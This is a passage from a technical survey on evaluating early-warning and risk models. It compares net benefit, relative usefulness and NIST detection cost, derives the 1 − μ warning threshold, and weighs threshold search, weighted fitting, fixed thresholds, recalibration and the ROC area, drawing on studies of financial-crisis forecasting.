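The horizontal axis of a decision curve shows both the preference and the probability above which patients count as treated. This threshold is right if the model's probabilities are calibrated, and a model with distorted probabilities loses net benefit. Holopainen and Sarlin's percentile outputs would score badly on such a plot, because at t = 0.2 they would give warnings in about 80% of quarters.

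*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, an older kind of plot from machine learning that shows loss instead of benefit. Net benefit always gives a hit a weight of 1, so the weight of a false alarm grows without limit as t rises, and the "treat all" line drops off the bottom of the chart. In a cost curve the two weights always add up to the same total, as μ and 1 − μ do. Converting loss to the net benefit scale means dividing it by μ, which enlarges differences between models by only 5% at t = 0.05 but makes them five times as large at t = 0.8. The same model is better at a given t in both plots, but a reader who judges by the gaps between curves could form quite different impressions from the two.

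### Speaker recognition: dividing by the default cost

A speaker-recognition system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. The event is a true match. A miss rejects the right person, and a false alarm accepts someone else. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs public evaluations of these systems and scores them by a detection cost:

detection cost = C_miss × P_target × miss rate + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × false-alarm rate

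C_miss and C_fa are the costs of the two errors, and P_target is the assumed share of true matches. In its plan for the 2018 evaluation, NIST divides the detection cost by a default cost, which is the lower of the costs of always accepting and always rejecting. This default cost is equivalent to the baseline loss. The normalised detection cost is therefore L(μ) divided by the baseline loss, with μ = C_miss / (C_miss + C_fa), and relative usefulness is one minus the normalised cost. Unlike in the economists' version, lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is no better than the baseline, and anything above 1 is worse.

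NIST set both error costs to 1, so μ is 0.5. The false-alarm rate still has much more weight in the score than the miss rate because true matches are assumed to be rare. *LEAP System for SRE19 CTS Challenge* (2020) gives the normalised cost for telephone speech as the miss rate plus β times the false-alarm rate, where β is 99 for a P_target of 0.01 and 199 for 0.005. This β equals k. The next table shows the scores for an invented system that rejects 5% of true matches and accepts 0.5% of impostors.

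| P_target | k | Normalised cost | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.145 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.545 | 45.5% |
| 0.005 | 199 | 1.045 | −4.5% |

A system that wrongly accepts one impostor in 200 can be very good or worse than useless, depending on the number of impostors per true match. NIST averages the cost over two assumed proportions of true matches, which were 0.01 and 0.005 for telephone speech in 2018 and 0.01 and 0.05 in 2021.

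NIST also reports two versions of the score, which economists could well copy. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) explains that the actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance by the error costs and P_target, while the minimum cost uses whichever threshold works best on the test data. The difference between them is the loss from a badly placed threshold, rather than from the system's inability to tell voices apart.

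Some users of the detection cost don't divide it by the default cost. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker-verification challenge, sets equal costs for misses and false alarms and a P_target of 0.01, but its formula doesn't include a default cost. Without the division, rejecting every recording gives a detection cost of only 0.01. A system with a cost of 0.008 therefore removes just 20% of this baseline loss, though it may look nearly perfect.

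The division also works with more than two possible answers. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides a system's expected cost by the lowest expected cost achievable by always making the same decision. A bank supervisor choosing between doing nothing, investigating and intervening could use this version, with a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome.

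### Where each field gets its base rate

The formulas agree, but the fields put different numbers into them.

| Score | Best fixed policy | Perfect model | Value of μ | Usual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative usefulness | 0 | 1 | μ | Share of events in the test data |
| Relative economic value | 0 | 1 | 1 − C/L | Observed frequency of the weather event |
| Net benefit | 0 or that of "treat all" | P1 | 1 − t | Prevalence in the study |
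| Relative utility | 0 | 1 | 1 − t | Prevalence in the study |
| Normalised detection cost | 1 | 0 | C_miss / (C_miss + C_fa) | Set by the organisers |

Meteorologists call their baseline "climate". Despite the name, the formula that ECMWF published in 1998 takes the frequency of the event from the cases being evaluated rather than from a long historical record. In ECMWF's example, those cases were forecasts for Europe in January and February of that year. The baseline therefore relies on hindsight, as it does in the real-time tests of crisis models.

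NIST avoids the problem by setting P_target itself, regardless of what share of the test recordings are true matches. The weights on the two error rates then stay fixed, as they do in Alessi and Detken's loss, and with equal error costs the θ in that loss is P_target. Scores from different years are comparable if the settings are the same. But a score describes a real application only if true matches are about as common there as NIST assumed.

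In medicine, the prevalence in a study can differ greatly from the prevalence in the population. In a case-control study, researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately, so they choose the base rate. Suppose half of the people in a study have a disease that affects 2% of the population, and a test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. For a doctor with t = 0.1, the study's base rate gives a relative utility of −90%, because treating everyone seems better than using the test. The population's base rate gives +26%. Rousson and Zumbrunn show how to adapt decision curves to such studies, which requires an estimate of the prevalence from elsewhere.

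## Choosing the probability at which to warn

A model that estimates probabilities can issue warnings only after someone sets a threshold. If the probabilities are correct, the error preference μ is enough to set that threshold.

### The 1 − μ rule

Suppose that a country has a probability p of being in the run-up to a crisis. If the authority stays silent, it misses an event with probability p, so its expected loss is μp. If it warns, it gives a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − μ)(1 − p). It should warn when

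μp > (1 − μ)(1 − p)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − μ − p + μp. The μp cancels, which leaves

p > 1 − μ

An official with μ = 0.8 should warn whenever the probability is above 20%. At exactly 20%, warning and staying silent have the same expected loss, 0.16. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 20% when r is 4, and 5% when r is 19.

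The rule also lets us infer a preference from a threshold. In 2013, American guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies the benefit of statins to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

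The base rate does not appear in the rule because a good forecast already reflects it. If crises become more common, the model's probabilities should rise and more of them will pass the 20% threshold, but the threshold itself should not change. A country's importance does not affect the threshold either, if it multiplies the cost of both errors by the same amount, so an official with μ = 0.8 should use 20% for both Germany and Malta.

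A wrong decision raises the expected loss by exactly the distance between p and the threshold, 1 − μ. When μ is 0.8, staying silent at a probability of 25% adds 0.05 to the expected loss, while staying silent at 60% adds 0.40. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this formula that also allows for gains from correct decisions.

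### Minimizing the loss over a whole sample

Sarlin and von Schweinitz reach the same threshold by minimizing the average loss over all observations. Let f(p) describe how common each probability is in the data. Below the threshold λ the model is silent, so the only possible errors are misses, and a share p of the observations at each probability are misses. Above λ the only possible errors are false alarms, with a share of 1 − p. Adding these up gives

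L(μ) = μ ∫₀^λ p f(p) dp + (1 − μ) ∫_λ^1 (1 − p) f(p) dp

Raising λ slightly turns the warnings at that probability into silences. This adds misses worth μλf(λ) and removes false alarms worth (1 − μ)(1 − λ)f(λ), so the slope of the loss is

μλf(λ) − (1 − μ)(1 − λ)f(λ) = [λ − (1 − μ)] f(λ)

The slope is negative when λ is below 1 − μ and positive when λ is above it, so the loss is lowest at λ = 1 − μ whatever the shape of f. The best threshold is therefore the same for a sample of mostly calm countries as for one of mostly fragile countries.

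Suppose all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. Misses make up λ²/2 of the observations and false alarms (1 − λ)²/2. With μ = 0.8, the loss is 0.08 + (λ − 0.2)²/2. The best guess without a model is to warn every time, which gives a loss of 0.10, so a threshold of 20% gives a relative usefulness of 20%. Thresholds of 10% and 30% both give 15%.

The loss curve is thus fairly flat around its lowest point. A moderately wrong threshold raises the loss only a little, because it leads to the wrong decision only in cases where the decision hardly matters. The flatness also makes the best threshold hard to find by trial and error, since many thresholds give almost the same loss and chance variation in the data can determine which one scores best.

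### The threshold for Alessi and Detken's loss

In Alessi and Detken's loss, a single miss adds θ/P1 and a single false alarm adds (1 − θ)/P2, apart from a factor that is the same for both. Comparing the expected losses as before gives the threshold

λ = (1 − θ)P1 / [(1 − θ)P1 + θP2]

At θ = 0.5, the warning threshold equals P1, the base rate. In the European data, an official with θ = 0.5 would warn at any probability above 8%, and one with θ = 0.4 would warn at any probability above about 12%.

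With this loss, the threshold depends on how common events are. In Holopainen and Sarlin's real-time test, where events made up 27% of the observations, an official with θ = 0.5 would have needed a threshold of 27%. A country with a 15% chance of a crisis would get no warning there, but it would get one in a sample where events made up less than 15% of the observations. The authority also has to estimate the base rate, and the threshold shifts with every new estimate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz prefer the other loss partly because only a change in preferences can then move the threshold.

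### Why calibrated forecasts cannot do worse than the best guess

If forecasts are calibrated and the official warns whenever the forecast probability exceeds 1 − μ, the expected usefulness cannot be negative.

For a case with probability p, the official chooses the option with the smaller expected loss, which is the smaller of μp and (1 − μ)(1 − p). The expected loss is therefore at most μp. Calibrated forecasts average P1, so the loss averaged over all cases is at most μ·P1, the loss from never warning. Likewise, it is at most (1 − μ)·P2, the loss from always warning. It therefore cannot exceed the smaller of these two losses, which is the baseline loss.

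Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, proved the equivalent result for net benefit in medicine, and call it "non-harmful decision making". It holds at every threshold a doctor might choose, but it guarantees only that the model does no harm. The model's usefulness is zero if every forecast is on the same side of the threshold, because the official then always makes the same decision.

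The guarantee also holds only for long-run averages. In a small test, the score can fall below zero by chance, especially because the usual baseline uses the test data's own base rate, which was not known when the forecasts were made.

A model doesn't have to be calibrated to beat both always warning and never warning. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats never warning if the share of events among the cases it flags is above the threshold probability. It beats always warning if the share among the cases it doesn't flag is below that probability. At μ = 0.8, where the threshold probability is 20%, the logit model on the European data passes both tests, with events making up 43% of the cases it flags and 1.8% of those it doesn't. Its outputs are percentiles, not calibrated probabilities, but it passes because Holopainen and Sarlin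 had searched for a suitable threshold on the percentile scale.

Hoessly also explains how poor calibration makes a model less useful. A model that overstates risks flags too many safe cases, and is most likely to do worse than never warning when the threshold is above the base rate. A model that understates risks fails to flag dangerous cases, and is most likely to do worse than always warning when the threshold is below the base rate.

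### Three procedures

Researchers can build the preference into a model after fitting it, during the fitting, or beforehand.

Researchers usually choose the threshold for an early-warning model by searching past data. They fit a logit or similar model and calculate a probability for every past observation. For each candidate threshold, they count the misses and false alarms it would have produced, then calculate the usefulness at the chosen μ. They use the threshold with the highest usefulness for future warnings and repeat the whole search when new data arrive.

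**Weighting the errors** changes the fitting itself. An ordinary logit model chooses its coefficients to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible, and each observation counts equally. In the weighted version each event counts μ and each non-event 1 − μ, so with μ = 0.8 the fit pays four times as much attention to an event. This inflates the outputs. If the true probability is p, the weighted model aims for

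q = μp / [μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p)]

The output q exceeds 50% exactly when μp is greater than (1 − μ)(1 − p), so the researcher warns above 50%. With μ = 0.8, a true probability p of 20% gives an output of 50%, and 8% gives 26%. Alessi and Detken's loss uses the weights θ/P1 and (1 − θ)/P2.

**Fixing the threshold in advance** takes the least work. The researcher sets the threshold at 1 − μ before seeing any data, fits an ordinary model, and warns when the predicted probability exceeds the threshold. Officials with different preferences can use the same model.

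Unlike changing the warning threshold, weighting requires a new model for each preference, with its own coefficients and outputs. Officials with μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9 would therefore have different numbers to report for the same country. But weighting lets the researcher make the model fit large economies more closely than small ones.

If the model has the right form and the data are plentiful, the three procedures lead to the same warnings, and the searched threshold tends to 1 − μ. (Sarlin and von Schweinitz's 2017 working paper gives the limit as μ, which contradicts its own proof. The version published in 2021 gives the correct limit.) The procedures differ when data are scarce or the model is wrong, and usually both are true for models of financial crises.

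### Tests on two crisis models

Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared the procedures on two existing models. One was Lo Duca and Peltonen's logit model of systemic financial crises, which uses 14 indicators, including asset prices, credit growth and the current account, and 1,729 quarterly observations from 18 emerging and 10 advanced economies between 1990 and 2010. A quarter counts as a crisis if an index of stress in the country's financial markets is in the top 10% of its values, and the events to be predicted are the six quarters before a crisis. Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated the model every quarter from the second quarter of 2005 to the second quarter of 2009, using only what an official could have known at the time.

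At μ = 0.8, the searched threshold varied between about 13% and 28%. A threshold of 13% suits someone who considers a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and 28% suits someone who considers it 2.6 times as bad, but the stated preference was 4 throughout. A country whose estimated risk stayed at 20% could therefore have received a warning in one quarter and none in another. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found no systematic link between the threshold and the frequency of crises that might have justified the movement, and concluded that most of the variation was noise.

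The next table gives the relative usefulness of each procedure. The last two columns come from a bootstrap, which tests how much a result depends on chance patterns in the data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz resampled the past data in blocks of 12 quarters to create 1,000 artificial histories, then counted how often each alternative beat the search.

| μ | Searched threshold | Weighted fit | Fixed threshold | Weighting beats search | Fixed beats search |
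|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.40 | 52% | 82% |
| 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.80 | −0.99 | −0.78 | −0.79 | 81% | 71% |
| 0.95 | −0.81 | −1.07 | −1.11 | 64% | 59% |

Every score is negative. The scores for the two higher values of μ are so low largely because the hindsight baseline discussed earlier was to warn all the time. At μ = 0.8, 47 of the 88 quarters that the fixed threshold left unflagged (53%) were events. By Hoessly's test, that share had to be below 20% for the threshold to beat always warning, so the model's probabilities were much too low.

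Both alternatives did better than the search at μ = 0.8, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider the most realistic preference. Most of the additional correct warnings came at the beginning of the warning windows, when an authority still has time to act. For Hong Kong, the search would have signaled only half a year before the global financial crisis, and the alternatives could have signaled a year earlier than that.

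The fixed threshold appears to have done better than the search almost entirely because it warned more often, rather than because its warnings were better placed. It issued 263 warnings, compared with 236 for the search, and had 13 more hits and 14 more false alarms. Its total loss was 7.6 units lower. But nearly half of the quarters in the period were events, so 27 additional warnings placed at random would have lowered the loss by about 7.2 units on average. The evidence for the weighted model is stronger, because it had 9 more hits than the search and 4 fewer false alarms. Its set of warnings would therefore have been better than the search's at any μ.

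At μ = 0.5, the search scored better than weighting and the fixed threshold, with 11 more hits and 5 more false alarms. Those two alternatives are identical there, because equal weights leave the model unchanged and both procedures warn at 50%. The search also scored better at μ = 0.95, although the alternatives did better in most of the bootstrap draws. Its advantage there rests on missing 9 events where each alternative missed 12, and the three extra misses could all have come from the run-up to a single crisis.

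The artificial histories in the bootstrap vary the data used for fitting, but the test period is always the one that led to the crisis of 2008. A figure of 81% therefore indicates that the advantage doesn't depend much on which past quarters the model was fitted to, but it doesn't show whether weighting would win before a different crisis.

The other model was Berg and Pattillo's probit model of currency crises, which is like a logit model with a slightly different S-shaped curve. It uses five monthly indicators for 23 emerging economies from 1986 to 1996 and has a 24-month forecast horizon. The test period, May 1995 to December 1996, was about 15% of the sample but contained almost a quarter of the events because of the approaching Asian crisis.

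The searched thresholds were steadier for this model, and the search did better on average than the alternatives over a larger range of preferences. Sarlin and von Schweinitz suggest that the two findings are connected, since a search has less noise to react to when crises are spread evenly over the sample. The search had a different fault here with Alessi and Detken's loss, choosing almost the same thresholds for θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, although raising θ from 0.5 to 0.7 makes a miss count 2.3 times as much relative to a false alarm.

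### Simulations where the right answer is known

The true probabilities of real crises are unknown, so Sarlin and von Schweinitz also generated artificial data. Each dataset had between 100 and 10,000 observations and three indicators, only one of which affected the chance of an event. Slightly less than 25% of observations were events. They used half of each dataset to fit the models and the other half to test them.

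As the number of observations grew, the average threshold found by the search approached 1 − μ, as the proof implies. But the thresholds still varied considerably between datasets even with 10,000 observations, which is far more than any study of crises has. The search nearly always had the highest usefulness on the fitting data, because it picks the threshold that did best there. On the test data, both alternatives had higher average usefulness than the search.

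The alternatives' advantage over the search was modest and, in most cases, not statistically significant. They did better in only slightly more than half of the simulations. Sarlin and von Schweinitz explain how they can still be better on average. Random variation moves the searched threshold to one side of the correct value. About half the time, the test data deviate in the same direction, and the search does slightly better than the alternatives. The rest of the time, the data deviate in the opposite direction, and the search does worse by a larger margin.

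Sarlin and von Schweinitz tried many variations, such as indicators that move together, indicators with extreme values and a model that leaves out the indicator that matters, and the results were nearly identical. But all of these datasets favored the fixed threshold because each event was drawn separately, so crises never broke out in many countries at once, as they did in 2008.

### When the probabilities are wrong

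The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it requires a forecast of 20% to mean a 20% chance. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a small medical example. Missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the correct threshold is one third. One group of patients has a 40% chance of disease and should get a warning. An overconfident model, which pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, gives this group 23%. The patients therefore get no warning, and the entire benefit of using one third instead of 50% is lost.

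Such distortions are common. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that naive Bayes models and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, while boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, tend to be underconfident.

The usual remedy is recalibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes and corrects the forecasts. In the logistic version, which dates from 1958, the researcher converts each forecast S to its log-odds, ln[S/(1 − S)], and fits a logit model of the outcomes with the log-odds as the only indicator:

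corrected log-odds = α₀ + α₁ × original log-odds

The intercept α₀ corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall, and the slope α₁ corrects forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough. In the medical example, the overconfident model had tripled the log-odds, so a slope of one third would restore the correct 40%.

Moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating the forecasts if higher forecasts always mean higher risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and then applying the cost-based threshold is the best possible rule for someone who sees only the forecast. They also show that the researcher can instead keep the original forecasts and set the threshold at the forecast value that corresponds to the correct probability. The overconfident model forecasts 11% when the true probability is one third, so a threshold of 11% leads to the same decisions as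 recalibrating and using a threshold of one third.

Searching for the warning threshold is justified only because the model's probabilities may be distorted. The search allows for this by choosing the threshold that worked best on the model's own scale. However, its result is also affected by noise in the data, a risk to weigh against the errors that a fixed threshold inherits from the probabilities.

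Mishra and colleagues prove that a risk score has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. An official with μ = 0.8 can therefore tolerate a model that gives 70% when it should give 90%, since both call for a warning. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that a model calibrated at only one point may be very unreliable elsewhere, so it cannot serve an official with a different preference.

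Recalibration can work even for very rare events if there are enough cases. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that predicts opioid use disorder, which affected 0.53% of patients in the prediction period. The model at first overstated the risk, so the researchers applied isotonic recalibration, which replaces the forecasts with a rising series of steps fitted to the observed frequencies. At a threshold of 0.9%, the corrected model achieved about half the net benefit of a perfect one. Never intervening is the better fixed policy at that threshold, so the model's relative usefulness was about 50%.

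Researchers who study financial crises have far fewer events to work with. To check a forecast of 20%, they need many quarters with forecasts near 20%, drawn from many separate crises, but the European data contain at most 15 crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that clustering can also bias the estimated probabilities, and that the fixed threshold depends more on accurate probabilities than the other two procedures do.

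The test period illustrates the difficulty. Events made up 19% of the data before the test period and 47% during it. If nothing else had changed, the correct odds of an event would have been about 3.7 times the odds the model had learned. A forecast of 6% would then have meant a true probability of 20%, so an official with μ = 0.8 should have warned at 6%. Neither recalibrating on data up to 2005 nor searching the same data could have revealed this.

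### Does weighting help?

Sarlin and von Schweinitz also propose weighting, which did slightly better than the fixed threshold in the crisis model for μ of 0.7 and above. This is plausibly because weighting makes the model fit best where the decision is close. But the weighted model still needs calibration, since its outputs have to be accurate near 50%.

Evidence from other fields is less favourable. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognize diseases in chest X-rays. They trained one version with pneumonia weighted 99 times as heavily as any other class. They trained the other without regard to costs and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. The second version's weighted loss was 7% lower on average over five runs, even though only the first had been trained on that loss. For two of the four diseases they tested this way, however,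 the two versions' diagnoses were equally good on average.

Autor and colleagues think heavy weights reduce what the model gains from learning. With a weight of 99 to 1, a true probability of 10% becomes an output of 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. Training then rewards the model for calling almost everything pneumonia and gives it little reward for telling the two cases apart. At the 4 to 1 that μ = 0.8 implies, the outputs would be 31% and 80%, which leaves much more to learn. The result is therefore a stronger warning about extreme weights in flexible models than about a logit model with 14 indicators.

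van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, studied a close relative of weighting. Researchers often rebalance their data before fitting a model, by duplicating events or discarding non-events until there are equal numbers of each. This has much the same effect as giving the events more weight. The data came from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. With a threshold of 50%, an ordinary logit model caught only 31% of the malignant tumours. Rebalancing raised the share to around 70%, but so did keeping the ordinary model and lowering the threshold to 19%, with a similar rate of false alarms. Rebalancing made the models no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

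Rebalancing did make the probabilities far too high, which is dangerous for anyone who takes them literally. At thresholds of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody. The same mistake is easy to make with weighting. A researcher who weights events by μ = 0.8 and then lowers the threshold to 20% has counted the preference for avoiding misses twice. The model will warn at a true probability of about 6%, as if a miss were 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

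For a simple model with roughly calibrated outputs, the fixed threshold is the best default. It performed at least respectably in the tests, and it keeps the model's output an ordinary probability. It also lets an authority explain a new warning entirely by a change in that output, as weighting does but a search does not. Weighting is a reasonable alternative when the preference is settled and the weights are moderate. A search makes sense when the outputs are clearly distorted and there are enough separate events to limit noise.

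### Indicators that are not probabilities

Many warnings come from a raw indicator, such as the gap between credit and its trend. The threshold 1 − μ is a probability, so it can't be applied to an indicator measured in percentage points. Researchers who use the signalling approach normally search for a threshold on the indicator itself, which exposes them to the same noise.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend turning the indicator into a probability with a logit or probit model that has no other inputs. The threshold of 1 − μ then corresponds to a particular value of the indicator. In an invented example, the fitted log-odds of a crisis are −3 + 0.2 × the credit gap. If μ = 0.8, the threshold is 20%, which has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The fitted log-odds equal −1.39 when the gap is about 8 percentage points, so the authority should warn when the gap is above 8. The result still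 depends on past data through the two coefficients, but these are estimated from every observation, whereas a search for the best threshold depends heavily on the few observations near it.

The other route compares how common each reading is before crises and in calm times. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) uses it to choose the level of a biological marker at which a blood test should count as positive. The method fits one smooth curve to the readings of people with the condition and another to the readings of everyone else. The height of the first curve divided by the height of the second is the likelihood ratio, and the best cut-off is where

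likelihood ratio = (1 − μ)·P2 / (μ·P1)

The right-hand side is the ratio k from the formulas for relative usefulness. It is 2.85 in the European data at μ = 0.8, so an official should warn at readings that are more than 2.85 times as common before crises as in calm quarters. This threshold depends on the base rate because a raw indicator, unlike a probability, doesn't already account for it.

Both routes give a single cut-off only if higher readings always mean more danger. A country might be at risk both when its currency is far above its usual value and when it is far below it. The likelihood ratio would then pass k at both ends of the scale, and the authority would need two cut-offs. A logit model with the plain indicator as its only input would miss this, because its probability can only rise or only fall as the indicator increases.

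## Where error preferences come from, and scoring without them

A threshold of 1 − μ is only as sound as the choice of μ, which researchers usually justify in a sentence or two. Holopainen and Sarlin chose 0.8 because they expected a warning to lead only to an internal investigation. That supports a μ above 0.5, but not 0.8 in particular. If a false alarm takes up only a few months of staff time, the same reasoning supports a much higher value.

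Alessi and Detken preferred a θ below 0.5 because central bankers are blamed for false alarms and can still soften the bust after a boom they missed. They were considering a different action, raising interest rates to restrain a boom. A central bank could accept both arguments and use a different preference for each action.

A third source of preferences is habit. Researchers often set μ near the share of non-events, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz put at around 80% in most samples. At that value, the baseline loss peaks and models look most useful. This choice also bases the assumed harm of a missed event on how rare events are, regardless of how much damage a crisis does. It is defensible only when samples differ in the length of the warning window, since a missed quarter should count for more when the window is shorter.

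### Deriving μ from costs

In principle, μ follows from the costs of crises and of prevention. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, set out the calculation in *Improving EWIs* [early warning indicators] *for banking crises*. They consider an authority that can make banks build up capital buffers before a possible crisis. The buffers cost R whether or not a crisis comes. If one does, they reduce its cost K by a fraction ψ.

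A false alarm therefore costs R. A miss costs ψK − R, because the authority loses the protection but saves the cost of the buffers. Dividing the cost of a miss by the sum of the two costs gives

μ = 1 − R/(ψK)

Drehmann and Juselius express the same result in terms of the ROC curve, whose slope at the best threshold equals k. The formula is also the same as 1 − C/L from weather forecasting, where L is the preventable part of the crisis's cost.

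The next table uses invented figures to show how much depends on ψ. In it, a crisis costs 20% of a year's output and the buffers cost 0.4%.

| Share of the crisis's cost that buffers prevent | Cost of a miss | False alarms that cost as much as one miss | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% of output | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 9 | 0.90 |

Few people would claim to know whether buffers prevent 5% or 20% of the damage, and the other inputs are uncertain too. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation by Drehmann that varied the cost of crises, their likelihood, and the cost and benefits of regulation within realistic limits. The resulting range of preferences was "surprisingly wide", with some officials caring almost exclusively about misses and others about false alarms.

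Economists have had the same trouble deciding whether to raise interest rates to restrain a credit boom. One analysis found that doing so costs more than it saves. Critics replied that the result depends on assumptions about how severe and how likely a crisis is, and how much interest rates affect that likelihood.

### Inferring μ from what officials do

Thresholds already in use are also evidence of preferences. The European Commission publishes a scoreboard of economic imbalances with a threshold for each indicator. *The European Commission's Scoreboard of Macroeconomic Imbalances* compares these thresholds with the ones a neutral policymaker would choose, and finds that the Commission generally sets them low, which produces more alarms. That suggests more concern about misses than Alessi and Detken attributed to central bankers. One would expect this if an alarm leads only to a closer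 look at the country. But the thresholds are weak evidence of the Commission's preferences if it didn't know roughly how many errors of each kind they would produce.

Officials can also choose from a list of achievable pairs of error rates. For the euro area, Alessi and Detken plot the miss rate and false-alarm rate at each threshold of the global M1 gap. They suggest that issuing a warning whenever the gap is in the top 15% of its past values looks reasonable, with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. An official who picks a pair this way doesn't have to state θ, although the choice implies a range of values for it. Converting that range into false alarms per miss is a useful check.

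### How much the choice matters

In Alessi and Detken's results for all 18 countries, both the best indicator and its usefulness change with θ. The M1 gap ranks first when θ is 0.2 or 0.3, third at 0.4, and outside the top five at 0.5.

Their results for eight euro area countries are steadier. One of two versions of the global credit gap, which differ in how they calculate its trend, is the best indicator at every θ they tested from 0.2 to 0.6. An official who knew only that θ was in that range could safely choose the indicator, but not the threshold. The best threshold at θ = 0.2 gives a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the best one at θ = 0.6 gives 85% and 34%.

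Holopainen and Sarlin tested 14 single indicators by cross-validation, at their usual preference of 0.8 and at 0.919, the share of non-events in their data. The table gives the relative usefulness of six of the indicators.

| Indicator | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.919 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt service ratio | 6% | 36% |
| Inflation | 6% | 33% |
| Current account | 0% | 21% |
| Loans to income | 0% | −5% |
| Stock price growth | −5% | 55% |
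| Credit-to-GDP gap | −7% | 49% |

The two indicators that score worst at a preference of 0.8 score best at 0.919. Six of the 14, including the current account and loans to income, gave no warnings at 0.8. Moving from 0.8 to 0.919 raises the weight of a miss from 4 false alarms to 11.4, a smaller change than the one between the first and last rows of the invented cost example. An official unsure which preference in that range to use could conclude either that stock prices are worthless as a warning sign or that they are the best single one available.

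### The area under the ROC curve

Because so little is known about the costs, Drehmann and Juselius argue for a measure that doesn't require a preference. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). The area is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a useless one, and it equals the probability that the indicator is higher for a randomly chosen event than for a randomly chosen non-event. There are also standard statistical tests for whether two areas differ by more than chance.

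Drehmann and Juselius calculated the area for four indicators in 27 economies with 25 crises since the early 1980s. The credit-to-GDP gap and the debt service ratio did significantly better than property prices and economic growth, with areas close to 1. They also calculated the area separately for each distance from the crisis. The debt service ratio was extremely accurate in the last four quarters and steadily less accurate further ahead, while the credit gap worked well even five years before. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), singles out the same two indicators.

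These results help explain the debt service ratio's modest scores in the previous table. Holopainen and Sarlin discarded the four quarters before each crisis, when this indicator performs best.

A short explanation from the same institution, BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014), describes the area as capturing the average gain over an uninformative indicator "across all possible preferences". This is appealing, but loose. The area averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and the preferences that those rates correspond to depend on the shape of the curve. The statistician David Hand worked out the implied weights in 2009. For calibrated forecasts, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* restates his result,

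1 − area = average loss / (2·P1·P2)

where the average runs over officials whose warning thresholds are distributed in the same way as the model's own forecasts. If a model gives most quarters a crisis probability of 1% to 3%, most of the weight falls on officials with μ between 0.97 and 0.99. A second model with more varied forecasts gets a different set of officials. Hand objected that the model then determines how much a miss matters, which is a judgement for the people who bear the costs.

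The area also includes parts of the curve that nobody would use. For example, two invented models for the European data each have one threshold worth using. Model A catches 60% of events with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Model B catches 95% with a rate of 30%. Straight lines from each model's point to the two corners complete its curve.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.78 | 0.83 |
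| Relative usefulness at μ = 0.8 | 46% | 10% |
| Relative usefulness at μ = 0.95 | 28% | 62% |

B has the larger area under its curve, but A is better for anyone who considers a miss less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. B's entire advantage in area comes from false-alarm rates above 35%, and A has the larger area below that. At rates above 35%, an official with μ = 0.8 would do worse than if they never warned, whichever model they used.

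The area under the ROC curve also doesn't show whether a model's warning thresholds were sensible. In one of Holopainen and Sarlin's real-time tests, the models were fitted without the most recent quarters, because their status could not yet be known. The random forest had an area of 0.970 and the neural network 0.969, but at μ = 0.8 the random forest removed only 15% of the baseline loss, while the network removed 72%. The random forest missed half of the events because the thresholds chosen on past data suited it badly.

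The area is a good measure when the number of warnings is limited. Suppose a supervisor has enough staff to inspect a fixed number of banks each year. The supervisor will inspect the highest-ranked banks, whatever their predicted probabilities, so only the ranking matters. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends the area for such cases if the number of inspections is unknown when the model is chosen. This reasoning doesn't apply to an authority that can open an investigation whenever the risk justifies one.

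### Plotting usefulness against μ

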